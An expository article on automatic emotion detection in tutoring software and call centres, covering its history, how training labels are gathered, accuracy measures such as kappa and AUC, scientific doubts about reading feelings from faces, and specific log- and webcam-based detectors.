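# Emotion Recognition in Tutoring Systems and Call Centres

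## What affect detection is and why tutors and call centres use it

Affect detection is the automatic estimation of a person's emotions, moods or related states from recorded signals such as keystrokes, faces, voices or text. It belongs to affective computing, the branch of computer science concerned with emotion. The broader word "affect" is used because several of the states that matter most in practice, including confusion and boredom, are not clearly emotions. Some tutoring programs estimate whether a student is confused, frustrated, bored or engaged, and adjust the teaching. Some call-centre software estimates whether a caller or employee is angry, frustrated or stressed. Companies use these estimates to route calls, prompt employees or review their work.

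### From signal to action

An intelligent tutoring system is software that teaches step by step and adapts to a model of what the student knows. A student using one might try to solve 3x + 7 = 22 by subtracting 7 from only one side, enter the same wrong line again, ask for a hint, and then do nothing for forty seconds.

For example, a caller phones an automated line to book a flight, and the speech recogniser returns the wrong city. He repeats the name more slowly and at a higher pitch, but gets the wrong city again.

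An affect detector, the program that turns such recordings into an estimate, follows the same steps for the student and the caller. It starts with a signal, which for the student is a time-stamped log of answers, hint requests and pauses, perhaps with webcam video. For the caller it is the audio, the transcript, or both. The choice of signal limits what the later steps can use, since a transcript leaves out tone of voice and a log leaves out the student's face.

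The system then computes numbers from the signal, called features. For the student, these might include the number of wrong attempts on the current step and the seconds since her last action. For callers, Ang, Dhillon and colleagues give an example in *Prosody-Based Automatic Detection of Annoyance and Frustration in Human-Computer Dialog* (2002), a study of 837 recorded dialogues with experimental travel-booking lines. They computed pitch, loudness, pauses and vowel length, and marked by hand whether the caller was repeating or correcting something. Long vowels, slow speech, high pitch and repetition were associated with frustration. Because some people's voices are usually higher than others', they estimated each caller's normal range. The first five utterances worked nearly as well for this as the whole call, because people are rarely frustrated that early.

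A model then converts the features into an estimate, such as a score of 0.7 for frustration. Developers train the model on examples labelled with the emotion considered correct, though people often disagree about which emotion that is. Large language models can process text or sound directly, so they don't need hand-designed features. Zhang (2025), in *Ensembling Large Language Models to Characterize Affective Dynamics in Student–AI Tutor Dialogues*, used three such models to rate the affect in students' conversations with an AI tutor. The ratings are based on the text of the conversations, not on students' own reports.

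In the last step, the system responds to the emotion it has detected. The tutoring program might offer a hint about doing the same thing to both sides, and the phone line might pass the caller to a person, which is the use that Ang and colleagues had in mind. Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026) work on an automated voice agent that phones patients after eye treatment. In *Does the Voice Matter?*, they chose to detect only frustration, partly because it has a clear response, which is to probe further, soften the tone or escalate. Many emotions don't have one. For example, it is hard to say what a booking line should do differently for a caller who is mildly sad.

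How accurate the estimate must be depends on how it is used. Calvo and D'Mello wrote in their 2010 review, *Affect Detection*, that detection need not be perfect but must be approximately on target. A needless hint wastes a few seconds of a student's time, but a wrong anger score in an employee's performance record could do much more harm.

### Which states, and why they differ

Researchers often describe emotions on two scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal runs from calm to excited. Anger is unpleasant and high in arousal, while boredom is unpleasant and low in arousal. The alternative is a list of named categories. Many researchers treat the two approaches as interchangeable, with each category covering a region of the space formed by the scales. But the two scales can't separate some emotions. Anger and fear, for example, are both unpleasant and high in arousal,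 so telling them apart requires a third scale, such as how much control the person feels.

*Emotion Recognition Agents in Real World*, a 2000 paper by Valery Petrushin of Andersen Consulting, describes an emotion detector for telephone messages to call centres. He had too few examples of some emotions, so he sorted messages into "agitation", which covered anger, happiness and fear, and "calm", which covered sadness and the normal state. These categories roughly separate high arousal from low, so they don't distinguish happy customers from angry ones.

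Tutoring researchers chose which states to detect by considering what makes students learn or give up. One influence was the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's theory of flow. San Pedro, Baker and colleagues summarise the theory in *Towards an Understanding of Affect and Knowledge from Student Interaction*, where they explain that a balance of challenge and skill produces high engagement, too much challenge produces anxiety or frustration, and too little produces boredom. They set out to test this with automated detectors in a tutoring system. If the theory is right, a bored student needs harder work and a frustrated one needs help. The right response to confusion is less clear. In Zhang's dialogues, confusion and curiosity often accompanied problem solving, while frustration was rarer but could derail progress. A program that quickly removed every sign of confusion might therefore remove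 some of the thinking too.

Call centres care about emotional states that lead to a complaint, a lost customer or an exhausted employee. Petrushin reported that anger was the most important emotion for them. But for automated lines, ten Bosch (2003) thought irritation and impatience matter more than happiness, fear or anger, because they show that the conversation with the machine is going badly, and the system can then change its approach or transfer the call. Call centres are also interested in stress, both in callers and particularly in agents, who take difficult calls for a whole shift.

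Research on voices has not followed these needs closely. *Unrequited Emotions* (Wong, Talat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 88 papers on speech emotion recognition, the estimation of emotion from recorded speech. The papers' stated motives include customer-service calls and education, yet 76% of the papers used the label "angry", 15% used "boredom" and only 3% used "frustrated". The survey did not count confusion as a separate label. A call centre or school that buys a general-purpose voice detector may well get one whose developers never trained it on the state the buyer wants to detect.

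### Where the idea came from

Rosalind Picard of the MIT Media Laboratory named the field in 1995. Her technical report *Affective Computing*, which she expanded into a book of the same title (1997), defined it as "computing that relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". Education was among her first examples. She imagined a computer piano teacher that follows the pupil's emotional state as well as the notes. It sets harder exercises if the pupil is doing well and is interested, and it slows down and encourages the pupil if it detects frustration and many mistakes. Distress without mistakes is ambiguous, because the piece might be a moving requiem or a piano key might have stuck, so the computer needs to know the situation as well as the pupil's facial expression.

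Picard used "recognizing emotions" to mean measuring behaviour that very probably corresponds to an underlying emotion. Other people can't observe a person's emotional state directly, only its expression in the voice, face or body. That expression can differ from the feeling, as when an agent sounds cheerful because the job requires it. She therefore sketched a hidden Markov model, in which the person is always in one of a few unseen states, such as interest, joy or distress, and moves between them with certain probabilities. Each state makes some observations more likely than others, such as a particular inflection of the voice. Given a series of observations, the program infers the most likely series of states.

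In education, Kort, Reilly and Picard, in *An Affective Model of Interplay Between Emotions and Learning*, proposed a computer companion that would recognise a learner's emotional state and respond to keep learning at the best pace. The best-known system to attempt this was AutoTutor, a University of Memphis program that teaches through conversation. *AutoTutor Detects and Responds to Learners Affective and Cognitive States* (D'Mello, Jackson and colleagues, 2008) described a version that estimated boredom, engagement, confusion and frustration from the dialogue and the student's posture and facial features. The system used these estimates in choosing its next teaching move, and its animated tutor displayed emotion in return.

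Petrushin worked on emotion detection for call centres over the same period. He began with a study of acted speech, *How well can People and Computers Recognize Emotions in Speech?*, in which thirty amateur actors recorded sentences in five emotional states and then judged the emotions in the recordings. This research led to a prototype in 2000. Every ten seconds one program checked a folder for new voice messages, and the detector scored each one. The detector was right about 77% of the time on acted messages. Another program ranked the messages by emotion, length and other criteria, suggested which employee should return each call, and published the list on a web page. Petrushin also foresaw live use, with feedback to the operator or a supervisor during a call, an idea covered by a 1999 patent application, *System and method for a telephonic emotion detection that provides operator feedback*.

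### Who is observed, and for whose benefit

In tutoring, the student whose emotions are detected is also the one meant to benefit. Calvo and D'Mello gave the usual reasoning that a program responding to frustration should raise motivation and learning compared with one that ignores it. Only trials with students can confirm this expectation. In *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors*, Vanacore, Closser and colleagues (2026) argue that tutors built on generative AI should keep affect detection as one of the proven methods of earlier systems, and complain that developers have largely ignored their lessons.

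In customer service, the caller may benefit from a quick transfer to someone who can help, while the company hopes to keep a customer. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of emotion in written customer service, lists real-time de-escalation, personalisation and quality assurance as uses for emotion detection. The researchers doubt that detecting an emotion already expressed does much to prevent escalation, and would rather predict the next one.

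Software that scores a caller's mood can just as easily score the agent's voice, and *A Baseline Multimodal Approach to Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) lists both agent performance and customer satisfaction among the things call-centre analytics assess. A prompt to slow down may help an agent through a bad call, but a score sent to a manager is closer to surveillance, and the agent, unlike the caller, can't hang up. The law also treats a company's relationship with its agents differently from its relationship with callers.

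### How to measure a detector

Accuracy, the share of all estimates that are right, is the most familiar measure but often the least useful, because the states of interest are usually rare. In one set of 564 patient turns (a turn is one stretch of speech) that Michael and colleagues labelled, 65 were frustrated, or 11.5%. A program that never reported frustration would be right on the other 499 and score 88.5%. A hypothetical second detector that flagged 80 turns as frustrated and was right about 40 of them would also score 88.5%.

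| Measure | What it counts | Never flags anyone | Flags 80, 40 correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all turns judged correctly | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| Recall | Share of frustrated turns caught | 0% | 61.5% |
| Specificity | Share of other turns left alone | 100% | 92.0% |
| Precision | Share of alarms that are right | No alarms | 50% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and specificity | 50% | 76.8% |

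Balanced accuracy distinguishes the two programs, so Michael and colleagues use it throughout. With more than two classes, it is the average of the recall for each class. It can still make a detector look better than it is, since half of the imaginary detector's alarms are false, which is a problem for anyone who acts on them.

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more real cases but usually brings more false alarms. AUC ("area under the curve") doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores above a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC also doesn't depend on the base rate, which is how common the state is in ordinary use. A detector could have the same AUC in a call centre where one caller in ten is angry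 and in another where one in a hundred is, but at the same threshold a much larger share of its alarms would be false in the second.

Kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by luck. Researchers use it to compare two human observers, or a detector with an observer. Its formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two observers watch the same clips of students. Each marks boredom in 10% of the clips, and they agree on 90% of them. If they had marked clips at random at those rates, both would have chosen "bored" in 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 of cases and "not bored" in 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. It is this low because, out of 100 clips, each observer marks ten as bored but they have only five of those in common, so when one sees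 boredom, the other agrees half the time.

A similar rate of raw agreement can indicate much more reliable labelling when the classes are evenly split. Two of Michael and colleagues' annotators agreed on 89% of 150 patient turns, half of them frustrated. Chance agreement was only about 50%, so their kappa was 0.78. Ang and colleagues' labellers agreed on only 71% of utterances in travel calls, but their kappa of 0.47 was slightly higher than that of the two imaginary observers who agreed on 90%. Ang and colleagues judged this agreement too low to work with, and training the labellers further did not improve it.

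## How emotions are labelled for training and testing

Developers train a detector on labelled examples, then test it on other examples with the labels hidden and count how often its answers match the labels. Nobody can check a label against the feeling itself, so a detector can only reproduce its labels, including their mistakes.

Random labelling mistakes make a detector look worse than it is, while consistent ones can make it look better. Suppose an observer labels clips of students who are frustrated half the time, and she gets 80% of the clips right, with random errors. A flawless detector of frustration would agree with her on only 80% of the clips and would look mediocre. If she instead mistakes every scowl of concentration for frustration, a detector trained on her labels would learn to do the same, and the test would count those mistakes as correct. A second observer with the same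 habit would agree with her, so high agreement between observers doesn't show that their labels are right.

### Emotions on request

The simplest method is to choose the label in advance. A researcher asks an actor to say a sentence angrily and labels the recording "angry", as Petrushin did with thirty amateurs. The label is the emotion the performer was trying to convey. This method produces clean recordings and as many examples of each emotion as the researcher wants, without anyone having to make a real caller angry.

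People often fail to recognise the emotion that someone else is posing. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review of research on facial expressions, describes an experiment that Paul Ekman reported in 1972. Researchers told short emotional stories to members of the Fore culture of Papua New Guinea and asked each of them to show how his face would look in the story. American students then watched videos of nine of them and picked one of six emotion words for each pose. They chose the intended word for 73% of the happy poses, 68% of the sad ones and 51% of the angry ones, but for only 27% of the surprised and 18% of the fearful ones. Guessing would have been right about 17% of the time.

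Acting also changes facial expressions. People posing an emotion make the expected face much more often than people feeling it, as Barrett and colleagues found by comparing studies of both. One explanation is that people pose what they believe an emotion looks like. If so, a detector trained on poses learns a convention that actors and viewers share. Better acting follows this convention somewhat less, but it also makes the expressions less consistent. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderately consistent and distinctive faces.

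### Asking the person

Self-reports capture only the emotions that people notice, can put into words and are willing to admit. Researchers can ask during the task, which interrupts it, or afterwards, when people may misremember how they felt. Naming an emotion can also change the body's response to it. Young children can say whether they feel good or bad, but they do not yet categorise emotions the way adults do.

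Online teaching lets researchers ask very large numbers of students how they feel. D'Mello and Jensen's *Emotional Learning Analytics* describes a study of Algebra Nation, an American mathematics platform, in which 69,174 students gave 133,966 reports of 18 states over a semester, or about two reports each. The researchers trained models to predict each report from the student's activity in the preceding five minutes. The correlation between prediction and report averaged 0.25 and ranged from 0.08 for surprise to 0.34 for happiness. Either the activity logs contain little information about these feelings or the reports are noisy, and the correlation can't show which.

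Kappa measures agreement beyond chance between two people judging the same thing, so it can't be used to check a student's report of a feeling that only the student has access to. Researchers can still compare the report with what others saw, but a mismatch doesn't show who was wrong. Ocumpaugh, Baker and Rodrigo point out in *Baker Rodrigo Ocumpaugh Monitoring Protocol (BROMP) 2.0 Technical and Training Manual* that a student, a classmate, a teacher and a trained observer could each name a different state for the same moment. More than one of them may be right, since a student can be confused and frustrated at once.

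### Watching a classroom

The labels for many detectors in tutoring systems come from BROMP, a procedure in which a certified observer works through a class and records students' behaviour and emotional states. Baker first used it in 2004 to record behaviour, and he and Rodrigo added emotional states in 2007.

1. At the start of the lesson, she enters the students' login names into a phone app in the order in which she will watch them. She also synchronises the phone with internet time.
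2. She stands diagonally behind the first student, watches with sidelong glances and tries to look bored, so that the class forgets about her.
3. She judges the student's behaviour and affect from everything she can see and hear, including the screen, the student's remarks, face and posture, and any dealings with classmates. She has 20 seconds. If the student's state changes in that time, she records the one she saw first.
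4. She picks one code for behaviour: on task, talking about the task, off task, or "gaming the system", which means exploiting the software to advance without learning. She picks a separate code for affect, usually boredom, confusion, engaged concentration or frustration. If she can't tell, if the state isn't on the list, or if the student notices her, she enters a question mark.
5. She goes on to the next student and keeps circling the class in the same order.

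Researchers then use the time stamps to match each code to the student's actions in the software. They train a model to infer the codes from the actions alone.

Collecting labels is slow, and it yields the fewest examples of the states that are most important for a tutoring program to detect. Ocumpaugh and colleagues print the record of a training session in which an observer made 33 observations of 15 students in about 18 minutes. She coded 23 as concentration, two as confusion, two as boredom and none as frustration, and entered a question mark for the other six.

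To certify a novice, a trainer and the novice start watching the same student at the same signal and code independently, preferably for at least 60 observations. The novice must reach a kappa of 0.6 for behaviour and for affect separately, and kappa is usually lower for affect. The calculation leaves out every observation in which either person entered a question mark, so the 0.6 applies only to moments that both thought they could judge. Researchers usually leave the question marks out of the training data as well. A deployed detector also receives unclear moments, and it scores them like any others unless its designers let it abstain.

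Ocumpaugh and colleagues rely on agreement between observers because they consider a gold standard for affect impossible to obtain. They warn novice observers that students may scowl when concentrating and that many smile when frustrated. Observers who look for particular cues agree with each other much less than those who judge the whole situation.

The codes also depend on culture. When the developers took BROMP to India, local researchers told them that students there considered it inappropriate to show frustration, so Indian observers code contempt instead. When the manual came out, only three of the nearly 130 certified observers had gained certification for a country other than their own. A school that buys a detector from abroad may therefore get one trained on judgements that its own teachers would not have made.

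### Annotators and language models

Most labelled speech is labelled by annotators who never met the speaker. They play a recording and choose from a list of emotions, so the label records how the speaker sounds to a stranger. Agreement between annotators varies widely. In the two studies of calls described earlier, kappa was 0.47 for travel bookings and 0.78 for frustration in patients.

Giving people a fixed list of emotion words raises agreement, because it stops them from giving the answers on which they would have differed. According to Barrett and colleagues, viewers who could choose from other words called scowling faces "determined" or "puzzled". A tutoring program needs to distinguish an angry student from a puzzled one.

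Annotators also differ in how much of the situation they know. *Context Reconsidered* includes a close-up of a woman's face whose emotional meaning changes once the reader learns that she is Serena Williams and has just beaten her sister at the 2008 US Open. Similarly, an annotator who hears a whole call may label a sentence differently from one who hears only that sentence. But a detector that scores single sentences then has to reproduce the first annotator's label without the information that annotator used.

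Large language models can now label emotions too. Zhang used three of them to rate students' conversations with a tutor, and a customer-care detector from 2026 was trained on labels from a language model. Each label is effectively a prediction of how a person reading the words would label them. This method is cheap enough for a developer to label every call instead of a sample.

Agreement among several models is weak evidence that their labels are correct, because the models learned from much of the same text and can make the same mistakes. It is more useful to compare the kappa between a model and human annotators on the same conversations with the kappa between the annotators themselves. If two annotators reach only 0.47 with each other, a model that reaches 0.47 with each of them is doing about as well as a third annotator would. If a developer uses the same language model to label both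 the training and the test calls, the test measures only how well the trained system imitates that model.

### Does the outside show the inside?

Observers, annotators and language models all infer a feeling from its outward signs. Barrett and colleagues object that these signs, at least on the face, vary too much to support the inference. They argue that a sign of emotion needs to be both reliable and specific. A scowl is a reliable sign of anger if angry people usually scowl, and a specific one if people who are not angry rarely do.

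A statistical summary of 76 studies with 4,487 participants found that people in an emotional episode made the predicted face 22% of the time on average, with rates from 11% to 35% for particular emotions. The correlation between the strength of the expression and a measure of the emotion averaged 0.31. This is better than chance, but most people did not make the predicted face. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 produced the smile with raised cheeks and crinkled eyes that is supposed to show real happiness. Whether a winner was interacting with the audience predicted this smile better than how happy he said he was.

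Specificity is harder to assess because most studies did not report how often people made the face without having the emotion. That rate affects how reliably a face indicates an emotion. In a hypothetical example, callers on video are angry 10% of the time, and they scowl 22% of the time when they are angry and 5% of the time when they are not. In 1,000 moments there would be 22 angry scowls and 45 others, so only a third of the scowls would come from angry callers. If callers who were not angry scowled 1% of the time instead, the share would be 71%.

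Bodily measurements do not solve the problem of labelling emotions, because the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweat, can go up, go down or stay the same when a person is angry.

The review is limited as evidence against affect detectors. It covers faces but not voices, words or logs, and its six emotions do not include boredom or confusion, although Barrett and colleagues think their conclusions apply to every emotion category studied so far. A log-based detector uses only the student's actions in the software, so it does not depend on expressions when it runs. But if it was trained on BROMP codes, its labels came from observers who were looking at faces, among other things.

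Every study in the summary also needed a way to tell which emotion was present, and nearly all relied on self-report, an observer's opinion or an assumption about what a film or an event makes people feel. Errors in these measures would lower the correlation even if faces were perfectly expressive, so the 0.31 reflects poor measurement as well as variable faces. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that such studies compare one human judgement with another. Developers use the same judgements as labels, so their labels can contain the same errors.

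Most of this research tested a few fixed patterns of muscle movement, but a program can use many more features. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* reports an experiment with 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, which identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. This is evidence that facial movements are systematically related to emotion. But a pattern found across tens of thousands of videos can still be a poor guide to a single face, and a detector in a classroom or call centre has to judge one face or voice at a time.

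### When a judgement from outside is enough

Developers can reply that a detector does not need to identify what a person feels. A teacher who sees a student looking frustrated goes over to help without first establishing what the student feels, and a detector that predicts when a teacher would do so could be just as useful. Anyone could also test its output against the judgements of new observers. Similarly, it makes sense for an automated phone line to transfer callers who sound angry to most people, even if some are only speaking loudly in a noisy street.

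Another defence of the labels is that detectors trained on them produce estimates that correlate with educational outcomes. D'Mello and Jensen describe detectors for ASSISTments, a mathematics tutoring system, that were trained on BROMP codes of 229 students. The researchers ran the detectors on old logs from 1,393 other students, and the estimates of affect and behaviour had absolute correlations of between 0.09 and 0.45 with standardised test scores. In a further study of 3,707 students, the estimates of affect helped to predict who enrolled in college several years later. The estimates therefore contain some information, even if "boredom" is not the right name for what they measure.

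Boredom detectors in tutoring systems may partly be measuring weak knowledge. They work from answers, hint requests and response times, which also show how much mathematics a student knows, and weak knowledge would predict test scores too. A link between boredom scores and test scores therefore supports using the boredom score to find students who need attention, but it gives much less support to a report that tells parents their child was bored.

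The reply is weakest when the score counts for or against a person. Suppose software marks down a call-centre agent for sounding irritated. If the score is meant to show that she was irritated, the objection from Barrett and colleagues applies in full. If it is meant to show only that annotators would have heard irritation, she can fairly ask who they were and whether her customers would have heard it too. An employer may legitimately care how agents sound, since a pleasant manner is part of the job, but the customers' own opinions are better evidence of that than a prediction of what annotators would think.

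An emotion score that correlates with outcomes may still be wrong for a given person. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation between people, so many individuals will be exceptions. In a call centre, an outcome such as a cancelled contract may also depend on a billing error that the agent did not cause.

In practice, companies may forget the modest version of the claim. Wong and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Boyd and Andalibi of patent applications for emotion recognition at work. In many of them, the applicants treated the software's output as the truth about a person's inner state, fit to inform decisions about hiring, firing and calling the police.

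### What speech researchers train on

Even a detector meant only to predict listeners' judgements needs labels from the kind of speech it will be used on. The survey by Wong and colleagues found that published research on speech emotion recognition rarely meets this condition. They narrowed 7,486 search results to 959 papers from leading journals and conferences on speech, language and machine learning. They then drew 108 at random, spread across years and venues, and dropped 20 that were mainly about something else. For each of the remaining 88, they recorded the stated purpose, the emotions and the datasets. After the three coders agreed on a common scheme, one of them coded most of the papers alone.

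Six datasets dominate. Of the 88 papers, 64% used at least one of them and 35% used nothing else.

| Dataset | Share of the 88 papers | Kind of speech |
|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 40.9% | Acted, partly scripted and partly improvised |
| EMO-DB | 17.0% | Acted, in German |
| RAVDESS | 9.1% | Acted |
| SUSAS | 6.8% | Simulated and actual stress |
| MSP-Improv | 6.8% | Acted by students in a laboratory |
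| RECOLA | 6.8% | Spontaneous, from people working together remotely |

Only 23% of the papers collected their own data, and most of those date from before 2016. In the papers from 2016 to 2024, IEMOCAP accounts for almost 60% of the data used, although it was released in 2008 and researchers' purposes had not changed in ways that made it more suitable.

The mismatch between data and purpose is clear in research on call screening. Wong and colleagues list 88 papers, 15 of which give the screening of emergency or customer-service calls as a purpose. Nine of these appeared by 2015, and seven of the nine made their own recordings, though not always of calls. The other six appeared from 2019 onwards. None of them collected any data, and all six used IEMOCAP or EMO-DB, which are recordings of actors.

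People express emotion differently in spontaneous speech than in acted speech. They also express themselves more subtly to a chatbot than to another person, and most datasets contain people talking to people. Callers to an automated phone line speak spontaneously and to a machine, so their speech differs from the training data in both ways. Detectors transfer poorly even from one set of acted laboratory recordings to another.

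Shared datasets let researchers compare methods. If every team tested on private calls, nobody could tell whether a new method was better or its calls were easier, and companies have good reasons not to publish their customers' conversations. But a higher score on IEMOCAP shows progress at recognising the emotions listeners hear in actors' speech, which may or may not carry over to a caller disputing a bill. Wong and colleagues suggest changing either the data, by staging conversations in which volunteers believe they are talking to a machine while a hidden person controls it, or the purpose, by using acted speech to study acting, for example in film and television.

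The survey covers research papers, but a company that sells call-centre software may have trained it on thousands of real calls that it never describes in public. Those calls could closely resemble the ones the software will analyse, but a buyer would still need to know who labelled them and how often the labellers agreed.

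## Detecting learners' states from tutor logs, faces and posture

A tutoring program has to record answers, hint requests and pauses in order to teach, so the cheapest affect detectors use only those records. Others add a webcam, eye tracker or body sensor. Developers of both kinds often train them on codes that observers assign using BROMP. The detectors differ in how well they reproduce those codes and in how often they can give an estimate.

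### From an observer's code to a classifier

The best-known log-based detectors are those for ASSISTments, a free mathematics platform that gives students immediate feedback, hints on request and, after a mistake, a series of smaller steps called scaffolding. In *Affective States and State Tests*, Pardos, Baker and colleagues (2014) used the early detectors, which were trained on 229 students, and found that the detectors' estimates correlated with test scores. In *Improving Sensor-Free Affect Detection Using Deep Learning*, Botelho, Baker and Heffernan (2017) trained newer detectors on 7,663 observations of 646 students in six schools.

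Researchers start with what a student did during the 20 seconds when an observer was judging her state. She might enter a wrong answer after 4 seconds and another 9 seconds later, then ask for a hint after 5 more. For each action, the researchers compute 51 features covering her answers, the time she took, and her use of hints and scaffolding on this problem and earlier ones. A pause appears as a long time before the next action.

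Some 20-second windows contain one action and others contain six, but a classifier needs the same number of inputs every time, so the researchers summarise each feature by its average, minimum, maximum and sum. For the student's response times of 4, 5 and 9 seconds, these are 6, 4, 9 and 18 seconds. Each window becomes 204 numbers and one code for the student's state, such as "confused".

Pardos and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each state, such as one to distinguish bored windows from all others. The rare states make this difficult. In the data that Botelho and colleagues used, students were concentrating in about 80% of windows, bored in 12%, and confused or frustrated in about 4% each, so a classifier can do well by almost always choosing "concentrating". The developers of the earlier detectors repeated the rarer examples in the training data until the states were balanced.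 They left the test data alone because the states are not balanced in a real classroom.

To test their detectors, Botelho and colleagues divided the students into five groups. They trained on four groups, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had served as the test. If they had split the windows at random instead, some of a student's windows would have been in the training data and others in the test data. The classifier could then have learned that one usually bored girl's slow pace means boredom and scored well on her remaining windows, but this would not help it with new students. Once a school installs the software, nearly all the students will be ones no observer has coded.

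Test data can also leak into training in less obvious ways. Botelho and colleagues cite Deep Knowledge Tracing, a neural network that predicts whether a student will answer the next problem correctly. The first reports showed a large improvement over older methods. Other researchers then found that the data contained duplicate records, so the network was partly predicting answers it had already seen. Without the duplicates, it did about as well as the older methods.

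### What the ASSISTments detectors can tell apart

The weakest of the affect detectors that Pardos and colleagues used scored 0.63 on A′, a measure similar to AUC, when tested on students outside its training data. The detectors for going off task and gaming the system both scored just over 0.80, according to D'Mello and Jensen. Unlike clicking through hints to get the answer, boredom may not leave direct evidence in the log.

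Botelho and colleagues replaced the separate classifiers with a recurrent neural network, which processes a student's windows in order and carries information from one to the next. Because an observer returns to each student only occasionally, the team treated two windows as consecutive only if they were within five minutes of each other. The version with the best kappa had a higher average AUC than the best earlier detectors on the same platform (0.77 compared with 0.66) but a slightly lower average kappa (0.21 compared with 0.25).

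| State | AUC | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrating | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Bored | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Frustrated | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| Confused | 0.72 | 0.09 |

The network scores confused windows higher than other windows 72% of the time, but kappa depends on its cut-off of 0.5, which separates the two poorly. The network had only about 300 confused windows to learn from. Repeating the rare examples, the remedy used for the earlier detectors, lowered the kappa for confusion to −0.01. Botelho and colleagues suspect that the network overfitted to the repeated sequences.

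Some researchers considered the earlier detectors usable for research on averages but often not good enough to trigger help for a particular student. Averages are more reliable because a year of work yields thousands of estimates per student, and random errors tend to cancel out. A tutoring program deciding whether to offer help now has only the latest few estimates.

Pardos and colleagues found that boredom during ordinary problem solving was associated with lower exam scores, but boredom during scaffolding was associated with higher ones. Confusion showed a similar pattern, and frustration was associated with higher scores. Perhaps students who already know the material find the smaller steps of scaffolding tedious. A program that responded to every "bored" estimate in the same way would ignore what the student was doing at the time, which its log records.

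Other researchers now treat the output of these detectors as if it were correct. *DASKT* (2025) simulates students' affect as they work through exercises and compares the results with whichever state the ASSISTments detector rated most likely. For frustration, the two matched 78% of the time. That figure measures agreement with the detector's estimate of an observer's judgement, not with the observer's judgement itself.

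### A webcam in a physics class

Webcams can record what a student does between clicks, which logs cannot, and many school computers already have one. Bosch, D'Mello and colleagues (2016), in *Using Video to Automatically Detect Learner Affect in Computer-Enabled Classrooms*, tested whether cheap cameras could detect affect in an ordinary school. They fixed $30 webcams to the monitors in a computer lab in the south-eastern United States, where 137 students aged about 13 to 15 played a physics game during their usual classes. Students talked, walked about, crowded around one another's screens and sometimes used their phones. Over two class periods, BROMP observers made 1,767 usable judgements of the students' affect.

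For each video frame, commercial software estimated the likelihood of 19 action units, which are numbered facial muscle movements such as 4, a lowered brow, and 12, the pull at the corners of the lips in a smile. It also estimated the position and angle of the head. A separate program measured body movement from the share of pixels that changed between frames. Bosch and colleagues summarised these numbers over the 3 to 20 seconds before each code an observer recorded, and trained a classifier for each state. They tested the classifiers on students left out of the training, and repeated the split 150 times.

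| State | Share of test cases | AUC | Real cases caught | Other cases wrongly flagged | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delight | 2.9% | 0.87 | 69% | 17% | 11% |
| Off task | 4.6% | 0.82 | 65% | 18% | 15% |
| Engagement | 74.7% | 0.68 | 66% | 39% | 83% |
| Confusion | 2.7% | 0.65 | 42% | 25% | 4% |
| Frustration | 14.3% | 0.63 | 59% | 37% | 21% |
| Boredom | 4.1% | 0.61 | 58% | 36% | 6% |

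The last column is calculated from the others. Learners would be bored in about 41 of 1,000 moments. The detector would flag 24 of those and 346 of the other 959, so only about one boredom alarm in 16 would be right. Bosch and colleagues also tried 14 kinds of classifier and several window lengths for each state and reported the best, which probably inflates the scores a little.

Delight was the easiest state to detect because delighted students smile and move a lot. The ten features most used to detect it all differed from their values at other moments by at least 0.8 standard deviations, while the largest difference for engagement was 0.16. Students were engaged most of the time, and an engaged face looks much like a neutral one. Bored students moved their heads from side to side and changed their distance from the screen, as they might when looking at a neighbour's computer.

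The software could not find a usable face in 34% of cases, and Bosch and colleagues left these out of the scores. The causes included poor light, turned heads, fast movement and hands in front of faces. These cases are probably not random, since a student may put a hand to her face because she is puzzled or turn away because she is bored. The scores therefore describe the detector's performance only on the easier two-thirds of cases.

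The researchers also built log-based detectors for the same game, using response times, level difficulty and the feedback the student received. These had a mean AUC of 0.57, compared with 0.67 for the face, but could be used in almost all cases. Their AUC was also much lower than the 0.77 for ASSISTments. That comparison is imperfect because the students, labels and method all differed, but an open-ended drawing game may also produce less informative logs than a series of algebra problems. A log-based detector has to be rebuilt for each new program, whereas a face detector might in principle be reused.

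### Posture, gaze and skin sensors

Bosch and colleagues describe earlier laboratory experiments by Kapoor, Picard and others that used more elaborate equipment. In one, a system using a pressure-sensitive chair, the face and the log distinguished interest from lack of interest with 87% accuracy, where chance was 52%. In another, a system using a chair, a pressure-sensitive mouse, a skin-conductance sensor, facial features and the log predicted with 79% accuracy when a user would report frustration, where chance was 58%. Because the signals were combined, these results don't show what the chair or the skin sensor contributed.

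Detectors that use body sensors may also need adjusting from one day to the next, because a person's resting heart rate and skin conductance change with exercise and mood. Picard and colleagues found in 2001 that physiological recordings of the same emotion resembled each other more within a day than across days. Bosch and colleagues' webcam detectors lost less than 2% when trained on one day's data and tested on the other's, though both days fell within the same short study.

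In 2009, Arroyo and colleagues used sensors in classrooms to record students' faces, posture, skin conductance and mouse movements. Their best models explained 69% of the variation in students' self-reported excitement and 46% in self-reported frustration. But they had only 20 to 36 examples per model and did not test on separate data, so it is unclear how well the models would work for other students.

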